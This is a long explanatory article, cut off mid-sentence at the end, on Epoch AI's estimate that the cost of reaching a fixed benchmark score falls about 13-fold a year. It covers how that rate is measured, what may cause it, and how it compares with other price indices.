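# Why the cost of a fixed level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year

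## What did Epoch AI measure, and how did it get 13-fold a year?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer first trains it by adjusting billions of numerical settings until the predictions are good, then runs the finished model to answer requests, which is called inference. The developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every later customer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points out that inference costs, by contrast, recur with each use. The cost of a single answer is therefore mostly the cost of inference.

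*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026), the blog post by economist Alex Tabarrok where many readers first saw the figure, credits it to Emberson and Roodman jointly. The figure is a measured rate, and explaining it first requires defining exactly what is falling.

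Models read and write text in tokens, which are pieces of text often shorter than a word. Providers sell inference by the token. They quote prices in dollars per million tokens, usually with one price for the input (the tokens a customer sends) and a higher one for the output (the tokens the model writes). The cost of a question is then:

cost per question = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

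Suppose a provider charges $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, and a customer sends a 200-token question. If the model writes 100 tokens in response, the question costs $0.0007. If it writes 10,000 tokens, the question costs about $0.05, or about 70 times as much.

Outputs of that length became common with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The tokens such a model writes before its answer are called reasoning tokens, and customers pay for them as they do for any other output. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk for the research group FAR.AI, the speaker explained that accuracy on many tasks improves when a reasoning model thinks for longer, so the same model can get a better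 score at a higher cost.

The price of a token is therefore a poor guide to the price of an answer. *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, gives the example of a model whose tokens are ten times cheaper but which needs thirty times as many for a hard problem, so its answers cost three times as much. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a similar pattern in the market, where reasoning models raised token use faster than token prices fell. Single results can also be very expensive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) mentions a reported $3,000 bill for running the OpenAI model that made a breakthrough on the ARC-AGI benchmark. Epoch AI's 2026 report counts dollars per question, whereas an earlier Epoch AI study used dollars per million tokens and found prices falling anywhere from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

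### From benchmark scores to a cost frontier

Comparing the price of an AI answer in 2023 with the price of one in 2026 is useful only if the two answers are of similar quality. Epoch AI therefore compares prices at a fixed benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly.

Roodman and Bye (2026) describe five benchmarks in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the longer report. The benchmarks cover mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. They include GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology that accounts of the work mention most often, and FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI runs both in-house, along with chess puzzles, mock papers for a school mathematics competition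 and a set of "mystery game" puzzles. All five benchmarks are probably among its in-house tests, since calculating a cost per question requires a record of how many tokens each run used.

Each model's score depends on how much is spent running it. At a low reasoning setting, or with a tight limit on tokens, a model writes little, costs little and misses more questions. With a larger budget, it costs more and may well score higher. Running the model at several settings gives a curve of score against cost, and Huxiu's essay describes Epoch's method as drawing one such curve per model. The curve gives c(m, S), the lowest cost per question at which model m reaches a target score S. Some models never reach S at any cost, so they are left out for that score.

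Laying the curves of all the models over one another gives the quantity that Epoch tracks, the fixed-performance cost:

C(S, t) = the smallest c(m, S) among all models m available at date t

Suppose that in a given month model A scores 75% for ten cents a question, model B scores 75% for four cents, and model C costs one cent but scores at most 70%. The fixed-performance cost of a 75% score is then four cents. A 65% score might cost less than a cent with model C. The cost frontier at that date consists of the cheapest model and setting for each score.

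For a given score S, C(S, t) stays flat over time until a new model, or a price cut on an old one, undercuts the previous lowest cost, and then it drops. It can therefore fall even if no existing model gets cheaper. To get the full saving, a customer would have to know which model and setting reach the score most cheaply, and switch as soon as a cheaper option appeared. A company that built its product on one model in 2024 and has stayed with it has seen only that model's own price cuts, which may be few. C(S, t) measures what customers pay, so it includes the seller's margin as well as the cost of chips and electricity.

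The last task is to combine the stepped cost curves for many scores on five benchmarks into one rate. If a cost falls by the same percentage every quarter, its logarithm plotted against time is a straight line, and the slope of that line gives the rate of fall. A fitted slope averages over the flat stretches and the drops, and it depends somewhat on the fitting method. Huxiu's essay stresses that other statistical choices give other numbers, and that 47% a quarter is a reasonable central value, not a fixed constant. Roodman and Bye likewise think their numbers are "reasonably representative of reality" but ask readers not to take them as exact.

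Epoch AI also calls benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. A reader of its summary, signing as Mira, made the objection more concrete. A company that wants finished work pays for the model's answer, but also for failed attempts, checking, and the person who signs off the result. Mira expected the total cost to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. This seems right, but it doesn't dispute the 13-fold figure itself, only its use beyond what Epoch measured, which was the cost of answering exam questions and puzzles to a given standard.

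### The arithmetic

A fall of 47% leaves 53% of the cost. The next quarter's 47% comes off that remainder and not off the original sum, so the quarters multiply:

0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 = 0.079, or about 1/13

A question that costs 30 cents at the start of the year costs 15.9 cents after one quarter, 8.4 cents after two, 4.5 cents after three, and 2.4 cents at the year's end. Over two years, the cost falls by a factor of 13 × 13 = 169. Roodman and Bye illustrate this with a $50,000 car whose price drops to $296.

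The same conversion works for the other rates in their summary, and it shows how far apart the rates are more clearly than quarterly percentages do.

| Rate | Fall per quarter | Share left after a quarter | Fall per year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 47% | 0.53 | 12.7-fold | 3.3 months |
| Mathematics, low end | 50% | 0.50 | 16-fold | 3.0 months |
| Mathematics, high end | 52% | 0.48 | 18.8-fold | 2.8 months |
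| Games, low end | 39% | 0.61 | 7.2-fold | 4.2 months |
| Games, high end | 43% | 0.57 | 9.5-fold | 3.7 months |
| Score just reached | 66% | 0.34 | 75-fold | 1.9 months |
| Same score two years later | 32% | 0.68 | 4.7-fold | 5.4 months |

Roodman and Bye round these to 13-fold overall, 16- to 19-fold for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. (The 10 presumably comes from a quarterly rate slightly above 43% before rounding.)

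### Mathematics, games and the FrontierMath jump

Quarterly cost declines of 39% to 52% compound to very different totals over three years. The cost falls about 370-fold to 850-fold for games and 4,100-fold to 6,700-fold for mathematics. A figure of 13-fold a year for "AI" in general is therefore an average across tasks whose costs have diverged by roughly a factor of ten since 2023. Even so, mathematics and chess puzzles are fairly similar tasks, since both have short, clear questions and answers that a computer can grade. There is no particular reason to expect the rates for legal drafting or customer service to fall within the same range.

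Costs also fall unevenly within some benchmarks. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026), costs on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. Some other tests showed steady improvement. TechSpot's reporter concluded that no single cost curve applies to every kind of reasoning.

A cost can stay flat for a long time and still fall quickly on average. If it doesn't change for a year and then falls 16-fold in a week, its average rate over the whole period is still close to 16-fold a year. But the average then depends heavily on when the data ends. If Epoch had ended its data in the spring of 2026, before the FrontierMath drop, the rate for that benchmark would have been lower, perhaps much lower, and readers would have had reason to think that progress on the cost of hard mathematics had stalled.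 This sensitivity is unavoidable when costs fall in steps, and it is worst for the hardest tests, where only a few models reach the target score and one release can greatly reduce the lowest cost of reaching it.

### New scores fall fastest

The rate also depends on how long ago a model first reached a given score. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a level of performance falls 66% a quarter when that level is new, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it is falling 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest one possible explanation, that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability.

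They describe the later pace as half the earlier one, which is true of the percentages. The slowdown is greater when measured by the time the cost takes to halve, which nearly tripled from under two months to more than five. Halving time is the better measure here because a cost cannot fall by more than 100%, so percentages bunch up near that limit however fast the progress.

The 75-fold figure is the annual rate at one moment, and the decline slows before a year is up, so the price does not fall 75-fold in the first year. If the decline slowed evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from the first rate to the second over the two years, a score that cost $1 a question when new would cost about 2.7 cents after one year and 0.3 cents after two. That is a 37-fold fall in the first year and a little under 10-fold in the second. A steady 13-fold fall each year would give 7.7 cents and 0.6 cents. The age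 pattern matters most to somebody deciding whether to buy a new capability now or wait.

If the cost of reaching a score falls 66% a quarter when the score is new and 32% when it is two years old, the overall figure of 47% depends on the mix of ages in the data. Assuming again that the decline slows evenly with age, 47% is the rate for a score that a model first reached about fifteen months earlier. A sample with more newly reached scores would give a faster average, and one that followed only the abilities models had in 2023 would give a slower one, even if the underlying technology were the same.

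### Thirty cents to four hundredths of a cent

Nearly every account of the report repeats the same example, a 75% score on GPQA Diamond. Roodman and Bye estimate that an OpenAI reasoning model, which they call o3 and date to 31 January 2025, could reach that score for an average of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna, which could reach it for $0.0004 a question. Roodman and Bye put the fall in price at 725-fold, presumably using unrounded prices, since the rounded ones give 750.

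This 725-fold fall is much faster than the average it is meant to illustrate. Epoch AI's table of model capabilities dates Luna to 9 July 2026, a little over 17 months after the end of January 2025. At 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen about 40-fold in that time, to three quarters of a cent. A 725-fold fall is nearly 100-fold a year, or 68% a quarter. That is slightly faster than the rate for brand-new scores, even though that rate should have slowed over the period. With the even slowdown assumed above, the cost of a score new in January 2025 would have fallen about 120-fold by July 2026. The example is genuine, as far as anyone has shown, but it comes from the fast end of the data.

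It is unclear which model the comparison starts from, because Epoch names o3 but gives a January 2025 date. In the same capability table, the model dated 31 January 2025 is o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, and the full o3 is dated 16 April 2025. The interval of "just under 18 months" also fits only the January date. Tabarrok and TechSpot both repeat the pairing of o3 with January, but they took it from Epoch, so they don't help settle the question. The ratio of the two prices is the same whichever model it was, but the annual rate depends on the starting date. Luna was released less than 15 months after 16 April 2025, and a 725-fold fall in that time would be about 210-fold a year. It is safest to describe the starting point as a model from OpenAI's o3 family and not to rely on the annual rate.

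TechSpot gives the threshold that Epoch tracked on GPQA Diamond as 81.25%, whereas the example uses 75%. These might be different thresholds, or 75% might be the same threshold corrected for guessing. Each GPQA question has four possible answers, so a model that knew 75% of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest would, on average, get a quarter of the remaining 25% right and score 81.25%. This is a conjecture from the arithmetic, but the match is rather exact for a coincidence. If it is correct, the example sets a higher bar than it appears to.

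Luna is also a considerably stronger model than o3. It scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number, against 147 for o3 and 141 for o3-mini. A 75% score on GPQA Diamond is therefore probably well below the best Luna can do. If so, the $0.0004 figure must come from low on its curve, at a setting where it writes very little. At an illustrative output price of $1 per million tokens, $0.0004 would buy 400 tokens, about a page of text at most, before paying for the tokens in the question. The example therefore combines at least two changes, in the price per token and in the number of tokens the model needs, and the ratio of 725 doesn't show how much each contributed.

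### Three measured years and two estimated ones

Roodman and Bye say in their summary that the price has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years, but the benchmark measurements described so far cover only the last three. For the earlier period, they rely on what they call coarser evidence. That period starts in November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3 and commercial inference of this kind began. TechSpot describes the pre-2023 figures as estimates from research and extrapolated trends.

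A 13-fold annual fall compounds to about 2,200-fold over three years and about 370,000-fold over five. The two additional years multiply the total by 169, but the evidence for them is much weaker. The pace may well have been similar from the start, as the coarser evidence suggests. Still, any proposed cause of the fall has to account first for the period since 2023, when reasoning models also arrived and made the number of tokens per question so variable.

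Roodman and Bye compare the 13-fold rate with those of older technologies, and find it four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing, six times as fast as that of computing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries. These multiples appear to compare logarithmic rates. TechSpot reports that battery costs fell 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, or 1.15-fold a year, and at that pace they take about 18 years to fall 13-fold. However, the computing series ends in 2001, and the other series run for decades, while the directly measured one for AI runs for three years.

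## Which causes do Epoch AI and its commentators name?

Epoch AI and commentators on its report name several causes: early price premiums that competition reduces, models that need less computation or fewer tokens, more efficient serving, and pressure from open models. They mostly mention or argue for these causes without estimating how much of the fall each accounts for. The few estimates come from OpenAI, which sells the model in Epoch's best-known example, and from research older than the report.

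### A premium that wears off

Roodman and Bye suggest that new capabilities briefly carry a premium, then competition and better technology drive the price down quickly, and in time the decline slows. They call this "one possible explanation" and offer it only for the age pattern.

This is a hypothesis, and it combines two causes, lower profit margins and lower production costs. Suppose a seller spends 2 cents to produce an answer and charges 10 cents. If a rival with an equally good model drives the price down to 4 cents, customers pay 2.5 times less although the technology hasn't changed. The price would also fall to 4 cents if the seller cut the production cost to 0.8 cents and kept charging five times its cost. The prices are the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes information about costs or margins.

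Epoch AI had earlier inferred causes from the fall in prices. In its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, a note on its older study of token prices treats the price cuts as a sign of "a more competitive market and large gains in efficiency". Both may well be true, but a fall in price shows only that something lowered it, so it cannot count as separate evidence for each. Nils Lehr, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary, raised another possibility, that investors are subsidising users.

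In Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) repeats the 13-fold rate but doesn't discuss its causes. Stewart turns to the consequences instead, since the number of AI agents customers want to run will depend on what capable ones cost.

### Cheaper to buy or cheaper to run

Tabarrok stresses that a given level of intelligence now requires far less spending on inference, which restates what Epoch measured. Tabarrok also writes that the leading models are becoming "cheaper to run" at any given level of performance. That is a claim about sellers' costs, while Epoch's data are about what customers pay.

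The difference matters for Tabarrok's conclusion about open models. Anyone can download and run an open model, so many companies can sell access to the same one, which makes it hard for any of them to charge much above cost. A good open model therefore threatens the business of OpenAI or Anthropic. Tabarrok thinks the threat is smaller than it looks, because the leading labs' models are getting cheaper as well as better.

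This argument is good if the labs' costs have fallen, since a lab can then match the price of an open model and still make a profit. It fails if the labs cut prices because of competition from open models, in which case the falling price is a sign of the threat. 爱范儿's *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, leans towards the second reading. It says that labs can charge a premium for each breakthrough only briefly, before competitors, open models and engineering improvements close the gap. It adds that a capability that sells a flagship model appears in small models within months and later becomes an ordinary option in cloud services.

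爱范儿 also says that, as a result, a new model must either be clearly a generation ahead, which can justify a high price, or offer an established capability very cheaply. Otherwise it is soon ignored, even if its benchmark scores are good. This plausibly explains why companies would cut prices sharply, but 爱范儿 bases it on how the market looks and gives no data on margins.

The same article opens with the observation that chips, electricity and data centres have become more expensive, and the electricians needed to build the data centres harder to hire, while the cost of getting a model to do the same task has fallen sharply. Sellers are therefore evidently not just passing on cheaper inputs. Hardware may still have contributed, because a chip that costs twice as much and produces four times as many tokens halves the hardware cost of each token.

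TechSpot comes closest to listing technical causes, though its reporter qualifies each with "may". A newer model may need less computing power or fewer tokens for a task, and providers may cut prices as they deploy more efficient systems. If a model needs half the tokens, the customer's bill for output halves even if the price per token stays the same, whereas halving the computation per token lowers the provider's costs but not the customer's bill until a provider cuts the price.

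Price cuts on existing models seem to explain little of the fall in cost. Zhu found that the prices of unchanged models fell by only about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026. Most of the saving must therefore come from new models, whose launch prices can reflect better technology, a thinner margin or both.

Martindale (2026) concludes in *The price of AI is crashing faster than the rate of Moore's Law*, an article for Tom's Hardware, that vendor loyalty and subscriptions have limited appeal when prices can fall this fast. This effect of falling prices could also become a cause, if customers who switch more readily force sellers to compete harder.

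### OpenAI's explanation of the Luna price cut

GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheaper model in Epoch's 725-fold example, is an exception to Zhu's pattern. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), published on 30 July, announced an 80% cut in Luna's price three weeks after the model went on sale. This was two months before Roodman and Bye's summary. The new prices were $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, which implies earlier prices of $1 and $6.

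Roodman and Bye do not say in their summary which prices they used, but the arithmetic suggests they used the new ones. Suppose a GPQA question takes 200 tokens. At the old prices, reading it would use half of the $0.0004 and leave enough for about 33 tokens of output, which is too few for much reasoning about PhD-level physics. At the new prices, Luna could write 300 tokens. The dates also fit, because Roodman and Bye put Luna "just under 18 months" after 31 January 2025, and the price cut came one day short of 18 months after that date.

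If so, a factor of 5 in the 725-fold difference came from a single price cut on an existing model. The remaining factor of 145 is the difference between Luna at its launch price and the older o3-family model. The reason for the cut matters a good deal to the example.

OpenAI attributes it to efficiency gains in the models, the systems that run them and the "harness", the software that connects a model to tools and files. Its engineers describe the work in *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026). They rewarded the models in training for efficiency as well as success, to teach them a more direct path through a task, which should mean fewer tokens. They also used GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, to rewrite the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on the chips. This and other improvements to those programs lowered the cost of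 serving by 20%. Improvements to a small helper model, which drafts several tokens at a time for the main model to check, made token generation over 15% more efficient.

These are real measurements of causes, by the company that has the data. They are also much too small to explain the price cut. If the two gains multiply, and if both apply fully to Luna, then the cost of serving falls to

0.80 ÷ 1.15 = 0.70

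of what it was, a saving of 30%. The price fell to 0.20 of what it was. A further 3.5-fold reduction has to come from somewhere else. OpenAI credits better load balancing, which spreads requests more evenly over the chips, with a dramatic reduction in serving costs, but attaches no number to it. The harness can't help much here, because its savings come from long tasks with many steps and tools, and a GPQA question has neither.

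The uneven price cuts are another reason to doubt that efficiency alone explains them. Luna's price fell 80%, the mid-sized Terra's fell 20%, and Sol's did not change, although OpenAI describes the serving improvements as gains across its systems. Smaller models might benefit more from some of these improvements. OpenAI may also have given up more of its margin at the cheap end of the market, where open models compete most directly.

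Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), a news report from the day of the cut, gives OpenAI's explanation and adds that cheaper Chinese open models had put OpenAI and Anthropic under more pressure to justify their prices. Axios does not say that this pressure caused the cut. OpenAI has an interest in describing a price cut as an engineering success, so the fact that it didn't mention competition is weak evidence that competition played no part.

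The newsletter Latent Space's *GPT 5.6 price cut by 20%-80%* takes the engineering explanation much further than OpenAI did. Its headline attributes a 13-fold fall in four months to "GPT 5.6 recursive self-optimization", meaning the model's work on its own serving software. (This is a different figure from Epoch's 13-fold a year.) The fall is measured from GPT-5.4, OpenAI's flagship in March, which cost $2.50 and $15 per million tokens and scored the same as Luna on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

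The token prices differ 12.5-fold, but Luna was already 2.5 times cheaper than GPT-5.4 at launch, and the two gains OpenAI quantified together come to a factor of 1.4. Self-optimisation may have contributed more than that through load balancing, but OpenAI's figures don't support crediting it with the full 12.5. Luna also needed its maximum reasoning setting to match the older model, so if it wrote more tokens, the cost per answer fell less than the price per token.

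Latent Space makes a better argument about an earlier fall in prices. Its writers had wondered whether that fall came from "noob gains", savings that a young industry makes only once. Their examples were the first serious optimisation of serving, the arrival of reasoning, and the switch to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. If these were the only savings, the decline should have slowed once everyone had made the same changes, but eighteen months later it had not. This counts against any explanation based on one early round of easy savings, although a succession of different one-off savings would produce the same steady fall. The newsletter also offers the slogan "Distillation is all you need!", meaning training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, but gives no evidence that OpenAI made Luna this way.

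### Training for the test

One proposed cause is training aimed at benchmarks, which would lower the costs Epoch measures without making AI cheaper for other work. 爱范儿 reports Epoch's caution that developers may have trained some models this way, and Latent Space discounts its own figures for the same reason. A small model trained heavily on GPQA-like questions could reach 75% at low cost and still do worse than an older, more expensive model on unfamiliar problems. Its low cost would then enter the cost frontier as if the two models were equally good.

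Neither source estimates the size of this effect, but Zhu has estimated it for a different index, which tracks token prices adjusted for model quality and fell about 2.1-fold a year. Zhu excluded benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that their questions may have appeared in training data. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but the annual rate shifted by a factor of about 1.6. Contaminated benchmarks can therefore rank models correctly but still misstate the quality gaps between them, which affect the rate of price decline. The 1.6 factor can't be applied directly to Epoch's 13-fold figure because the two measures are built differently.

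*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives the most direct measurement of the technical causes. It estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed for a given result about 3-fold a year. The estimate uses only open models, to limit the influence of competition on prices, and divides out the falling price of hardware.

| Cause | Who names it | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early premium, then competition | Roodman and Bye; 爱范儿 | Suggested for the age pattern; argued from the state of the market |
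| Pressure from open models | 爱范儿; Axios | Argued; mentioned as background to the Luna cut |
| Less computation for the same result | TechSpot; *The Price of Progress* | Mentioned; measured at about 3-fold a year, before Epoch's report |
| Fewer tokens | TechSpot; OpenAI | Mentioned; described as an aim of training, without a figure |
| More efficient serving | TechSpot; OpenAI | Mentioned; measured in part, at roughly 30% for two improvements combined |
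| Distillation | Latent Space | Mentioned |
| Training for benchmarks | 爱范儿; Latent Space; Zhu | Mentioned by the first two; Zhu measures the effect of contamination on a different index |
| Investor subsidies | Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye | Argued |

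## Do other measurements find the same fall?

Other studies that follow the cheapest model able to reach a fixed score also find rapid price falls, of at least 5-fold a year. Zhu's price index for the whole market falls only about 1.7-fold a year. Both can be right because they measure different things, but the size of the fall to be explained depends on which measure is used.

### Other studies of the cheapest model

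Epoch AI's older estimate, that token prices fall 9-fold to 900-fold a year, comes from Adamczewski's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). Epoch AI took several milestones on six benchmarks, such as GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, and tracked the lowest price per million tokens among models that matched each one.

The top of that range comes from a very short series. In May 2024, GPT-4o scored 53% on GPQA Diamond at $7.50 per million tokens. By December, a small Microsoft model, Phi 4, matched that score at $0.12, a 62-fold fall in seven months. Epoch AI's fitted line for this milestone falls close to 900-fold when extended to twelve months, but no price in the data fell that far. The largest total fall was about 860-fold, in the price of matching GPT-3's score on a general-knowledge test, and it took almost three years. At the slow end of the range,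 the price of a 71% score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell 27-fold in eighteen months.

Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last. Roodman and Bye later found that costs fall fastest when a score is new. This suggests why the caution was sensible, since a milestone with only a few months of data shows only the fast early phase.

The estimated rate also depends on the fitting method. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024. Those two prices alone imply a fall of about 27-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI's fitted line gives 40-fold.

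Costs on programming tasks fell at a similar pace. WeirdML is a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code and gets several attempts to improve it. GPT-4's June 2023 version cost about $0.60 a task. By the summer of 2025, an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, could match its score for about $0.0014 a task. Across all score levels, the cost of a given score halved roughly every two months, which is a 64-fold fall each year. Other reasonable ways of fitting the line give halving times of 1.67 and 2.37 months, so the yearly fall could be anywhere from 33-fold to 146-fold. Aider Polyglot, a test of 225 programming exercises with a shorter record, gives halving times between 1 and 2.5 months.

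*The Price of Progress* found that the cost of a given score fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year.

### A price index for the whole market

Zhu wanted a measure closer to a consumer price index, which would show how prices changed across all the models on sale after adjusting for quality. There are two standard ways to build one. A matched-model index follows each product's price from month to month and averages the changes. A hedonic index estimates how price depends on quality, then how much the price of a given quality has changed.

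Suppose a market has two models in January, and two more arrive in February:

| Model | Test score | January price | February price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | $2 | $2 |
| B | 60 | $4 | $4 |
| C | 50 | not on sale | $0.50 |
| D | 60 | not on sale | $1 |

The matched-model index compares the prices of A and B with their own earlier prices and shows no change. C and D enter it only in March, when their prices can be compared with February's. The hedonic index includes them at once. Ten extra points double the price among both the old and the new models, and the average score of the models on sale is 55 in both months. Their average price (a geometric mean, as is usual for price indices) falls from $2.83 to $1.41, so the price of a given quality has halved. A customer who wants the cheapest model that scores 60 now pays $1 instead of $4, a 75% fall. The same market therefore gives a fall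 of zero, 50% or 75%, depending on the method, and Epoch's method corresponds to the 75% figure.

For the real market, Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from archived copies of web pages. The quality measure is a capability scale that Zhu fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models. It uses a technique from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams, which estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each candidate together. About 500 models had both a price and a place on the scale. Zhu then fitted this equation to their prices:

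log price = constant + β × capability + month effect

Here β measures how much price rises with capability, and the month effects show how the price of a fixed level of capability changes over time. The price is per million tokens, with three input tokens for every output token.

Zhu finds that between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model index fell 7% a year and the hedonic index fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. The 95% interval for the hedonic fall is 10% to 59%. Zhu reports the two annual falls as 0.07 and 0.51 in natural logarithms, where a fall of x leaves e^(−x) of the price.

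The first version of Zhu's paper gave a faster fall of 2.1-fold a year (0.73 in natural log units). Its data ended in August 2026, the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of archives. The index fell sharply that month, yet among the 203 models with a price in both July and August, the median price change was zero. Zhu concluded that the drop came from the change of source, and the November 2026 version leaves August out of the main result.

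New models account for almost all of the fall. The average posted price per token of the models on sale rose slightly, by 0.07 a year, while their average capability rose a good deal. The typical new model cost about as much per token as the models it surpassed.

The fall also came in steps, with half of it in February and September 2025. The models that entered Zhu's data in February included DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese reasoning model, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Those added in September included GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, and GPT-5 nano alone accounted for 43% of that month's change in the index. In both months, the models already on sale moved the index by no more than 0.002.

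From January to July 2026 the index had a net rise of 0.05, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. Starting one month later would have excluded the February 2025 step and lowered the annual rate from 0.51 to 0.43. Because the index moved unevenly over the eighteen months, the result is a poor basis for a forecast.

### How a 40% fall and a 13-fold fall can both be right

A 13-fold annual fall is a drop of 2.56 in the natural logarithm of cost, five times Zhu's 0.51. The price of a given quality across the market roughly halved over the eighteen months of Zhu's data, whereas at 13-fold a year the lowest cost of a fixed score would have fallen 47-fold.

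Part of the gap arises because Zhu's index averages over the whole market. It gives every listing the same weight, so an expensive old model that hardly anyone uses counts as much as a popular new one. Epoch's cost frontier, by contrast, drops a model as soon as a cheaper one reaches the same score.

Zhu also tracked only the cheapest model, but this did not close the gap. The lowest token price fell about 1.6-fold a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and 2.3-fold among those above the 75th percentile. Both thresholds were low by the end of the period, when more than 250 models cleared each of them, and the cost of long-established abilities falls more slowly. Even so, tracking the cheapest model instead of the whole market can't explain a fivefold difference by itself.

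The choice of models has a larger effect in one part of Zhu's data. Zhu had records of how much customers used 56 models in 2025 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. Their quality-adjusted price fell 7-fold a year (1.94 in logs), or about 22-fold (3.07 in logs) when Zhu weighted each model by its use. These rates have wide intervals and cover one marketplace in one year, but they suggest that the prices of the models people were buying fell much faster than the market average.

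Epoch and Zhu also measure different things: Epoch tracks cost per question, and Zhu's index tracks price per token. If a new model reaches the same score with a tenth of the tokens, at the same price per token, Epoch's cost falls 10-fold and Zhu's index doesn't change. But Zhu's index probably overstates how much the arrival of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini lowered the cost of a finished answer, because it reflects their higher scores but not the length of their answers.

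Zhu tried to build an index of the price per completed task. Three versions gave a rise of 0.31 a year, a rise of 0.79 and a fall of 0.48, and the interval for each includes zero. The main problem was that Artificial Analysis had measured token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month.

The task index also covers only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier. Zhu therefore says that the index cannot test Epoch's 13-fold rate. This is correct, because a series that leaves out most of the cheapest models can't show how fast the lowest cost fell.

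Roodman's measurements also begin earlier, in 2023, whereas Zhu's main result begins in January 2025. But an earlier start doesn't obviously produce a faster fall. When Zhu fitted one equation to all the data from February 2024, the rate was only 0.26 a year, with an interval that includes zero. Zhu also cites an OECD index of AI prices, which covers more kinds of model and fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025. That is a rate of 0.88 a year, or 2.4-fold, which is still far below 13-fold.

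The end date may matter more. The steep drop in FrontierMath costs that TechSpot describes came in mid-2026, when Zhu's index was flat. Zhu's main series ends in July 2026, so it probably also leaves out Luna's price cut at the end of that month.

*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 post from CatalystNeuro, a company that makes software for neuroscience data, tracks the lowest cost per task at a fixed score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. For one score, that cost fell from $1.22 in February 2026 to $0.022 in August, a 56-fold fall in under six months. Zhu's index was flat over nearly the same months. Zhu also took prices from Artificial Analysis, so the difference probably comes more from method than from the underlying prices.

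The 56-fold figure is an extreme case, like the comparison of o3 and Luna. The six months it covers include Luna's price cut, and CatalystNeuro puts the fall over the past year at only about 30-fold. Multi-step tasks of the kind AI agents carry out make up 34% of the index and coding another 24%, so the rapid fall in cost extends beyond exam questions and puzzles, at least on tests.

These measurements make a 13-fold annual fall believable for somebody who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, but they do not support that rate for AI prices in general. Zhu's figures are list prices, so growing discounts could have made the prices customers paid fall faster, but the discounts would have to be enormous to close the gap.

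### Do leaked test questions exaggerate the fall?

All these measurements depend on benchmark scores, which contamination of the training data can inflate. Suppose a large model answers 75% of an exam correctly for 10 cents a question. A new small model costs a tenth of a cent a question and would score only 65% on fresh questions of the same difficulty, but training on similar questions lifts its exam score to 75%. The cost frontier at 75% then falls 100-fold at once, even though the large model is still the cheapest way to get 75% of new questions right. One such model is enough to distort the measurement, because the frontier includes only the cheapest model at each score.

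Contamination makes the cost appear to fall faster only if it affects newer or cheaper models more. Newer models have had more chance to train on a benchmark's questions, since these spread after publication. GPQA Diamond came out in November 2023, eight months after GPT-4, so the original GPT-4 could not have trained on the published test.

A benchmark can become unreliable quickly. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of progress. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explained that the company had stopped using the benchmark because of flawed tests and leakage into training data.

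Zhu looked for signs of contamination in the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale. Among models of equal overall ability, release year should not affect the score on any one benchmark, but it did on six of the nine with enough data, including GPQA Diamond. Another check, which compares models released before and after a benchmark's publication, also flagged the mock mathematics papers that Epoch runs. Contamination would produce these patterns, but so could other differences between models from different years.

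Removing the six flagged benchmarks leaves the ranking of the models almost intact, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old order and the new, but slows the measured fall in prices. The size of the change depends on how the calculation allows for uncertainty in each model's capability, and Zhu reports three ways of doing so:

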